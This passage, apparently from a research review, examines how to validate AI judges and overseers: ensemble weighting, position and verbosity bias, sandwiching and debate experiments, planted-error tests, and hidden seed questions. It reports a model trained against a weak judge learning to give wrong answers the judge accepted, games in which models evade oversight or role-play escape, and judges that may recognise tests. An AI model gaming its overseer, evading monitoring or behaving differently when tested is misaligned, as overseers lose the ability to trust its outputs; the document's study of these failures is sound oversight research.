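| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
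| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat both the vote and the average on every set. CARE-SVD lost to the vote on three sets, and Dawid–Skene lost by 15 percentage points on two. Zhao and colleagues count CARE as the most accurate method on five of the six sets, but they use whichever of its two versions did better on each set, which an assessor could not know without labels.

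These gains may not carry over to other panels. In Ahn's tests on samples of 50 items, CARE's correlation with human ratings was close to that of the plain average, perhaps because five judges provide too little information to separate quality from confounders. On Kohli's panel, even weighting the nine judges by their measured accuracy raised the majority vote's accuracy on the first set of sentence pairs only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The judges' accuracies ranged from 64% to 72%, so weighting them could help little. Voting or averaging does about as well when the judges are similarly accurate, and it avoids Dawid–Skene's occasional large failures.

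### Reliability scores compared with labels

Ba and colleagues developed a risk score that estimates which of a panel's verdicts are doubtful. They tested it on five sets of items and calculated it without the labels. MMLU is an exam with an answer key, while Chatbot Arena records which of two answers a user preferred. The table compares the majority vote's error rate on all items with its error rate on the half that each method rated safest. The simpler method uses only how close the panel's average probability is to 50%.

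| Data set | All items | Safest half, simpler method | Safest half, risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 22.9% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 29.0% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 19.0% | 16.0% |

The risk score did better on all five, but the improvement on HaluEval, a test of spotting invented content, was negligible. The results in the last two rows are uncertain because those tests used only 83 and 40 items. The score also separated right from wrong verdicts better than the alternatives when at least 80% of the judges agreed. In one Chatbot Arena case, every judge preferred the first answer, but the user had preferred the second. The score flagged this verdict because the judges' probabilities were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

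A judge can also look reliable when its ratings have almost no relation to people's. Choi and colleagues examined seven models that rated texts and images. The image ratings had the highest marginal reliability, at 0.80 to 0.96, well above the accepted minimum of 0.7. But their item-by-item correlation with human ratings was close to zero, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for the text ratings. The image judges failed the other test, of stability under small changes to the prompt. This failure was a reason to distrust them, but it did not show that they were rating something different from what people rated.

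A low reliability figure can be just as misleading. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each containing a known selection of ten facts, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which facts each answer contained. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, it was wrong 4.7% of the time. Its verdicts scored 0.522 on KR-20, a standard reliability statistic, while perfect verdicts on the same answers scored 0.523.

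Zhu then simulated sets of answers, varying how similar the answers in each set were. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, the reliability statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu therefore criticises Choi and colleagues for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model cannot judge. All seven of their models scored between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether chatbot replies were understandable. If nearly all the replies were understandable, a perfect judge might have scored just as low.

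### Faults that agreement hides

Some of the errors that judges share come from simple preferences, such as position bias, a preference for the answer shown first or second. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers in LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict on 32% of the pairs, and the more accurate MiniMax models did so on 12% to 15%. If one answer in each pair is better, a judge that changes its verdict on 15% of pairs must be wrong at least 7.5% of the time, averaged over both orders.

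Judges with the same position bias will agree more often if they see the answers in the same order. All nine of Kohli's judges tended to favour the first answer on RewardBench, despite instructions warning against it. Randomising the order for each pair stops this bias from favouring one chatbot overall, but judges who see a pair in the same order can still make the same mistake on it.

AI judges can also favor longer answers. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers and measured a verbosity bias of 55% for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 13% for the MiniMax models. Zhao and colleagues found traces of the same preference in ratings of peer reviews, where one of the confounders CARE identified had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

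A panel can accept a response that contains no answer. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, the judges saw the correct answer and had to decide whether a response matched it. When the response was only the words "Thought process:", the majority vote accepted it 67% of the time and CARE-Tensor never did. When it was only the word "Solution", the vote accepted it 56% of the time and CARE-Tensor 37%.

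A judge's preference for models from its own family is harder to detect, because their high scores may be accurate. Goel and colleagues used exam questions with answer keys to distinguish bias from accurate marking. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the key. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, at 51% against 41%.

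Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Choosing a judge from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee fair marking. Kim and colleagues describe how this happens when a judge marks other models against its own answers. It accepts any mistake it would make itself, which inflates the scores of weaker models. It also rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong, so it underrates models better than itself.

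### Items on which competent people disagree

Suppose 55 of 100 annotators think that sentence A implies sentence B, and 45 think that A neither implies nor contradicts B. If all nine judges give the second answer, Kohli's method counts nine shared errors, although nearly half of the annotators gave the same answer.

The same method makes people look more independent than the models. Kohli estimates that a panel of human annotators is worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. But the most common human answer is correct by definition, so a misunderstanding that most people share never counts as an error, while one that the models share can.

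Mistakes in labels from one person or a small team can also make judges appear to share errors they didn't make. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and treated their own ratings of 450 of these pairs as the truth. The average correlation between the models' errors was about 0.65. But if the human rater was too harsh on one résumé, every model that rated it fairly would appear too generous, and these apparent errors would be correlated. Random mistakes in labels may matter less. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, flipping up to 10% of the labels at random raised the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226.

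On a set of technical questions, Yang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.62 for the best judge and 0.56 for people, but the judge does not necessarily know more than the people do. A judge can exceed the usual level of human agreement just by giving the more common answer. If 70% of people give one answer to every question and 30% give another, two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time, while a judge who always gives the more common answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

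To validate a judge on such items, an institute must decide what the judge's answers should represent. If it wants a group's most common view, it can compare the judge's verdicts with those of the group's majority. If it only wants to rule out unreasonable verdicts, it can check whether each one falls within the group's response set, the range of answers that Guerdan and colleagues ask raters to provide.

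Counting the AI judges' votes is a poor way for an institute to learn how opinion is divided. On Kohli's sentence pairs, disagreement among the AI judges correlated only 0.30 with disagreement among people. The institute could instead ask each judge to estimate what share of senior researchers would call a finding important. A survey can establish the correct answer, so findings the institute has already surveyed researchers about can serve as seed questions for the rest.

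## Experiments with overseers weaker than the system they judge

When an AI system is more capable than its overseer, the overseer can't simply check its answers. Researchers study this situation with seed questions, whose answers they know and the overseer does not. They then use the known answers to count the overseer's mistakes. The results apply to real oversight only as far as performance on seed questions transfers to it.

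### An early demonstration

Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then assess the results. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants answered exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), or had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story (QuALITY). They could chat with a language model that was often wrong.

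| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants using the model did better than the participants or the model alone, but the results come from only four people per test. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person from each test who had beaten the model without help, which makes it harder to see when help fails. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model. A real overseer can't learn this way, although accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

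Even when the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY, so confidence could not safely replace an answer key.

### Debate with human judges

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which they assign a single AI system an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time.

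In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 people in total, on little-known scientific and technological developments. The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after they heard the arguments.

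| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Judges in Rahman and colleagues' study also had better-calibrated confidence after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy. Lower scores are better, and the judges would have scored 0.25 after consultancy if they had always answered 50%.

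The improvement Carro and colleagues report is less certain than it looks. Their debate judges started below 50% accuracy, so they would have improved to about 50% even by tossing a coin after the debate. The final figure corresponds to 53 correct judges out of 92, and coin tosses would produce at least that many correct answers about 9% of the time.

They had more success with groups. When several judges read the same debate and voted, weighting each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

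### Debate with AI judges

Results for AI judges are mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. But accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 (a drop that could be due to chance) and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small model.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests an explanation. In its version of debate, a stronger model solves a programming problem or visual puzzle, an equally capable critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges the solution. The baseline is fairer than ordinary consultancy because the solver argues for its own answer instead of an assigned one. Judges are scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

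The critic improved this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge did its own checking in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an assessor can test both conditions on seed questions before adding a critic. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so longer debates may not be worthwhile.

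A cooperative format may suit weak judges better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the AI advisers try to resolve their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% for the weakest judges but lowered them by about 3% for stronger ones.

These experiments test fixed models, but developers also use judges' verdicts to train models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on maths problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. They used the correct answers only to measure the model's accuracy. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy eventually fell, because the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Although the judge never changed, a seed score from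 before the training would have overstated its accuracy afterwards.

Adding a critic, trained to convince the judge that answers were wrong, kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when it was rewarded using the correct answers. But Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which the judge favoured.

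### Help for human judges

An overseer can also divide the work with an AI judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI system checked 1,918 factual sentences written by a language model. The AI system was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI system was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI system 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

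Showing people the web pages and quotations that the AI system had found raised accuracy further, to 91.3%. Also showing them the system's verdict, with its reasoning or confidence, led them to repeat its mistakes. The evidence stopped helping once people had more practice.

Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold partly because it gave the best results on these sentences, which an overseer without an answer key couldn't have known. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) set their thresholds on separate questions and gained much less. Combining people with an AI model raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence did not identify those questions.

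Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. The people's accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had got right, so people were mainly adopting its correct answers rather than catching its errors.

### Counting planted errors

A direct way to test an overseer is to plant known errors and count how many it finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system tested found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the paper reported every measure.

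The number of planted errors found does not measure false alarms, so a system that criticises everything will score well. One version of GPT-5.5 found 66 planted errors but made 704 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake. Twelve language models reviewed 114 pairs of code modules that describe digital circuits, with one correct and one flawed module in each pair. The models saw one module at a time. The last column of the table gives J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one.

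| Judge | Flawed modules passed | Correct modules failed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 0.32 |

GPT-4.1 did slightly better than Claude Haiku 5.5 on flawed modules, but it also rejected most of the correct ones. Some judges rejected flawed modules for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of them but identified the actual flaw in only 41%.

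### Planted and natural errors

Mahmud also compared planted errors with natural ones, which AI code generators had made by accident, in the same 42 circuit designs. Across the twelve models, the judges missed 9 of 504 planted errors (1.8%) and 28 of 504 natural ones (5.6%). A test with planted errors alone would have understated the judges' miss rate on natural errors by a factor of about three.

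One likely reason is that a planted error often changes a single symbol and leaves everything around it correct, so the error visibly conflicts with its surroundings. With a natural error, the author wrote the surrounding code to fit it. The author's own checks have also removed the obvious natural errors from a finished report.

AI-written errors may also be unusually tidy. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), the models mostly produced programs with one clear logical mistake, while students' mistakes were more varied and harder to classify. Human annotators still mistook 84% of the AI-written programs for students' work, so errors can look realistic even when they don't represent the range of mistakes students make.

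Planted errors can be easy or hard to find, depending on which ones the assessor chooses. Litvak replaced his first set with a harder one because the models found those errors too easily. The best system's 71% therefore reflects his choice of errors as well as the system's ability, and is not an estimate of how many natural errors it would find.

In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes planted in published AI papers. It also flagged 316 possible mistakes in unaltered papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%). The 83% measures how often the checker is right when it reports a mistake in an unaltered paper, but not how many such mistakes it misses.

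### The agent score difference

An overseer's accuracy depends partly on how honest the AI system is. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give the example of a judge who believes whatever the system says. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was free to choose which answer to argue for, it chose the correct one for over 90% of a sample of maths questions. The gullible judge would therefore be over 90% accurate without providing any oversight.

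They propose measuring how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth. Let t be the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer after the system argues for it, and f the probability that the judge gives to a wrong answer after the system argues for that. Then

agent score difference = ln t − ln f

If t is 0.8 and f is 0.6, the difference is 0.29. For the gullible judge both are 1, so the difference is zero.

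The logarithms can give odd results. A judge with t = 0.2 and f = 0.1, who hardly believes anything, scores 0.69. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues report their results with a version based on the Brier score, which simplifies to 2(t − f). This version gives 0.4 to the judge with t = 0.8 and f = 0.6, and 0.2 to the sceptical judge. If a judge only accepts or rejects answers, the average of t is the sensitivity and the average of f is one minus the specificity, so this version equals twice J.

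In a small trial with 100 maths questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate had the highest score difference. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer without hearing any argument. Calculating this difference still requires known answers, because researchers have to tell the system which side to argue.

### Widening the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how an overseer's chance of success changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games, and gave each model one Elo rating, as in chess, for overseeing and another for evading oversight. The overseer's chance of winning is

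1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of succeeding against an evader with an equal rating and a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers then estimated how each rating in a game depends on general ability, measured by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena. The table shows the estimated success rates when the evader's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

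| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

These figures assume that developers can bridge the gap in steps, using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 70% chance of success each have a 49% chance of both succeeding. The figures use the best number of steps for each game, and they fall further for stronger systems even when the gap stays the same.

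Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a judge could choose the correct side half the time by tossing a coin. The other games are also simplified. Engels and colleagues note that people could easily spot many of the hidden faults, and that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The estimates are more useful as evidence that success depends heavily on the task than as predictions of how often real oversight would fail.

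### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what illness the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial knowledge.

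Suppose the institute asks an AI judge which of four types of flaw caused each failed replication in a set. The institute also has a specialist in each type. For each case, it picks one specialist at random and asks whether that type of flaw was the cause. If the specialist says no, that rules out one of the four answers.

A judge with accuracy A always avoids the ruled-out answer when it is right. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. The share of cases in which the judge avoids the ruled-out answer is therefore

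q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If the judge avoids the ruled-out answer in 90% of cases, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. At that accuracy, the institute needs about 386 of these partial answers to match the precision of 100 complete ones.

The method needs specialists who are reliable in their own subject, because with four options each percentage point of error in q changes the estimate by three percentage points. The list of options must also contain the correct answer. The method doesn't help with pass-or-fail verdicts, since ruling out one of two answers is the same as choosing the other.

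### From checkable to uncheckable tasks

No experiment can directly test whether accuracy on checkable tasks predicts accuracy on uncheckable ones. Researchers can only measure how well accuracy on one checkable task predicts accuracy on another, and for AI judges it is often a poor predictor.

How well AI systems find errors can depend heavily on the field. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Three AI systems found 18% to 27% of the false statements about cited work in the astrophysics papers and 58% to 60% of those in the machine-learning papers. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models have better knowledge of the machine-learning literature. However, the study used different models to plant the errors in the two fields, so the errors may also have differed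 in difficulty.

A method that helps with one task can fail on another. Xu and colleagues split difficult questions into parts and asked people to answer the parts on which the AI model was unsure. This improved accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points on three sets of questions about facts, long texts and expert knowledge, but did not improve it on three tests of detecting deception. They suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about and not whether someone in it was lying. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether splitting up alignment research makes it easier to judge, because some parts may be as fuzzy as the whole.

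A judge's accuracy on the same task can also change with the prompt. When Mahmud asked GPT-4.1 to trace each circuit step by step and give its reasons before its verdict instead of after, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Hanea and Nane's advice to give seed questions the same format as the target questions therefore applies to AI judges too.

The stated purpose of a task might also affect how carefully an AI judge works. If a judge took less care over safety research than over ordinary coding, a high score on coding questions would overstate how carefully it reads safety reports. An assessor can check for this by giving the judge the same seed questions with different stated purposes.

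To test transfer between types of task, the institute can leave out a whole type. It could score its judges on statistical errors and coding errors, predict how well they will do on flawed experimental designs, and check the prediction against known answers. This is a harder test than holding back random questions.

### Errors in the answer key

A judge's correct answers can also be marked wrong when the reference answers contain errors. Mahmud found that six of the 120 modules labelled as flawed in an early version of the test were correct and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of the flaws that the models appeared to miss. Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) report a similar problem in *TheoPhysEval*, a set of unpublished physics calculations. Several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers were at first marked wrong because the human solutions contained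 errors.

Mistakes in the key matter more as judges improve. Suppose a judge gives the correct pass-or-fail verdict on 99% of reports, and the key is wrong about 2% of reports, independently of the judge. The judge will disagree with the key on about 3% of reports, and the key will be wrong in two-thirds of those cases.

An assessor can find many of the answer key's mistakes by reviewing every case where the judge disagrees with it. Elasky and colleagues used debates between models to find programming problems whose automatic tests did not match their instructions. But reviewing only the disagreements overstates the judge's accuracy, because it misses cases where the judge and the key are both wrong. To find those, the assessor must also recheck a random sample of the answers on which they agree.

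## Assessing judges in a working oversight pipeline

Researchers can mark every verdict in an experiment, but judges in a working system make thousands of routine decisions that nobody verifies. Data-labelling companies, airports and forensic laboratories deal with this by hiding cases with known answers among the real ones. These hidden cases, called seed questions, measure routine performance only if the judges treat them like the rest of their work.

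### Hidden gold questions

Companies that pay online workers to label data mix their seeds, which they call gold questions, with ordinary items and reject the work of people who get too many gold questions wrong. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or 20 for 400 labels. With 20 questions, a company can detect carelessness but not small differences in skill.

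*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) describes a study with two sets of gold questions, one to filter the submissions and one to check the filter. The first set rejected 38.8% of submissions. Participants who passed it also passed the second set 97.5% of the time, so performance carried over from one set to the other. The ordinary items gave better evidence that the filter worked. For example, a compressed video that should look the same as the original had an average rating of −1.9 with an older set of gold questions and −0.09 with the new one, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

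*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can collectively identify gold questions and then take more care over them than over the rest. The video researchers recommend making sure that a file's metadata doesn't give away the expected answer. An AI judge that reads a whole file could pick up the same clue.

Gold questions also tend to be easy. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes choosing questions with highly certain answers to check annotators who compare language models' responses. These questions catch careless annotators, but a careful annotator could pass all of them and still misjudge difficult comparisons.

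### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airport security screeners rarely see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener notices the threat and then gives the screener feedback. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

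In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport had an average hit rate of 88% on threats digitally added to X-ray images. Earlier studies had reported about 80% to 90%. The researchers then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. About 34% of images with projected threats had a visible fault, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to a bag.

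If screeners noticed every unrealistic threat, a hit rate of 88% would mean they noticed only 82% of the realistic ones, since (0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66 = 0.82. Screeners who learn to look for the faults in unrealistic threats could also improve their scores without getting better at finding real weapons.

### Blind tests in a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, began hiding mock cases in its workload in 2015. Its quality staff invent a suspect and an incident, prepare evidence such as blood with a known alcohol level, and submit it through the police property room. They aim for mock cases to make up 5% of each section's monthly casework.

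Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that analysts had completed 901 of these mock cases by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily. They had recognised 51 of them, or about 6%. The clues included unusually neat handwriting on forms, bullets that looked too clean, and a gun from the laboratory's own collection. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for each mock case they spot, charges them $1 for a wrong guess, and uses their reasons to make later cases more convincing.

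Some unexpected results were the quality staff's fault. One analyst found methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine, because the staff had contaminated it.

Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) reports that the programme reached 4,078 blind cases in its first ten years, and that preparing the evidence took roughly 5,000 hours. Mock cases can also end up in real records. According to minutes of the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025), the laboratory accidentally uploaded two test profiles to CODIS, a DNA database. A research institute that plants flawed safety reports would have to stop anyone from acting on them.

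A satisfactory result is not always a correct one. Firearms examiners decide whether two bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun, and they may answer "inconclusive". Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report no false matches and no false exclusions in 51 blind cases. But examiners answered "inconclusive" on 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer, or 43%. (Neuman and colleagues give 40.3%, which includes 29 unsuitable items in the total.)

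Examiners gave a definite answer on only 37 of 143 comparisons between items from different guns. Even if those 37 answers were independent and all correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 8%. An institute that lets its judges abstain should therefore publish the abstention rate beside the error rate.

### When judges recognise a test

A judge who recognises a test may become more cautious. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025) reanalysed the Houston data and found that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had spotted the test, according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026). Laboratories don't usually count that answer as an error, so it is a safe choice for an examiner who knows it will be checked. But the evidence is thin. Only 3 of the 11 examiners had spotted a test, and the journal has opened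 an investigation after complaints about the paper.

Judges who recognise a test can also put more effort into it than into their usual work. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although they would analyse a real sample only once.

Tests that everyone recognises as tests may also be too easy. In the United States, a major supplier's firearms tests usually produce error rates of 1% or less, and its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines an exception from 2023. Examiners compared three similar bullets with one from a known gun, which had fired none of the three. About 19% of the answers were false matches, or 37% if inconclusive answers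 are excluded. The supplier marked "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common answer, so the official mark was partly a proxy score.

All this evidence concerns people, so it applies to AI judges only by analogy. The institute could test whether another language model can tell its planted reports from real ones. If that model does better than chance, the judges may also be able to recognise the planted reports.

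### When flaws are rare

Some examiners in the 2023 test had assumed that at least one bullet must match. Expectations can also make judges miss what they are looking for. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that screeners detect a smaller share of threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to report one.

This can happen without any loss of skill. Suppose a judge forms an impression of how suspicious each report is. The impressions average 0 for sound reports and 2 for flawed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the judge fails every report above some threshold. The threshold that minimises the total number of mistakes is

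threshold = 1 + ½ ln(share sound / share flawed)

| Share of reports that are flawed | Threshold | Flawed reports caught | Sound reports failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The judge can tell flawed reports from sound ones equally well in all three rows. But a judge who catches 46% of the flaws in everyday work would have a specificity of 84% on a test in which half the reports were flawed.

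Airports use threat projection partly to counter this effect, since it makes threats more common. The measured hit rate then applies only while the airport keeps projecting threats.

A language model that reads each report in a separate conversation doesn't see how common flaws are, so its threshold may not change. Its instructions or other reports in the same batch could still lead it to expect flaws at a certain rate. The institute can test this by varying the share of flawed seeds between batches.

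Random checks are also less informative when flaws are rare. If 1% of reports are flawed, a random sample of 100 will contain one flawed report on average. The institute would then have to estimate specificity mostly from planted errors.

### Correcting a large set of verdicts

Suppose the institute's pile has grown to 2,000 reports and an AI judge passes 70% of them. On seeds, the judge passes 90% of sound reports and 40% of flawed ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the share of reports that are sound:

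(0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 60%

If real flaws are harder to spot than the planted ones, the judge might pass 50% of the flawed reports in the pile. The share would then be (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 50%. The 2,000 verdicts fit both figures equally well.

The correction doesn't show which reports are flawed. If 60% of the reports are sound, the judge has passed 70% of the pile, made up of 54% that are sound and 16% that are flawed, so 23% of the reports it passed are flawed.

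Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an approximate variance for the corrected share:

variance = [q(1 − q)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)²

q is the judge's pass rate on M reports, and θ is the true share of sound ones. The judge passes a share s of sound reports, estimated from n₁ sound seeds, and a share f of flawed reports, estimated from n₀ flawed seeds. With 60 sound seeds and 40 flawed ones, the 95% margin of error for θ is about 16 percentage points. Checking 100 random reports and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about 10 points.

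Using the judge makes the estimate worse partly because dividing by s − f, which is 0.5 here, doubles every error. The seeds also provide no direct information about the share of sound reports in the pile, because the institute chose how many seeds would be flawed.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues tested 56 pairings in which one language model judged another's exam answers. The correction would have needed fewer human labels than direct checking in only six pairings, and in none on a second exam, which included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 had answered 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

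### Prediction-powered inference

The institute can get more from 100 checks by drawing the reports at random from the pile. Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's pass rate on the whole pile and corrects it by the judge's average error in the sample:

estimate = pass rate in pile + (share sound in sample − pass rate in sample)

Suppose 63 of the 100 checked reports are sound and the judge had passed 74 of the 100. The estimate is then 0.70 + (0.63 − 0.74), or 59%. The method doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It also doesn't assume that results on planted errors carry over to the target reports, because the checked reports are a random sample of those targets.

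A later version gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = share sound in sample + λ(pass rate in pile − pass rate in sample)

A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth should get a weight of zero, so that the estimate uses only the direct checks. In the example, the best weight is about 0.57, and the estimate is 61%.

| Method, with 100 known answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction from seeds | ±16 points |
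| Random checks without the judge | ±10 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±8 points |

The last margin is slightly too narrow because the institute has to estimate the weight too. All the methods that use random checks depend on the sample being random. If it isn't, finding 63 sound reports out of 100 shows only that between 3% and 98% of the 2,000 are sound.

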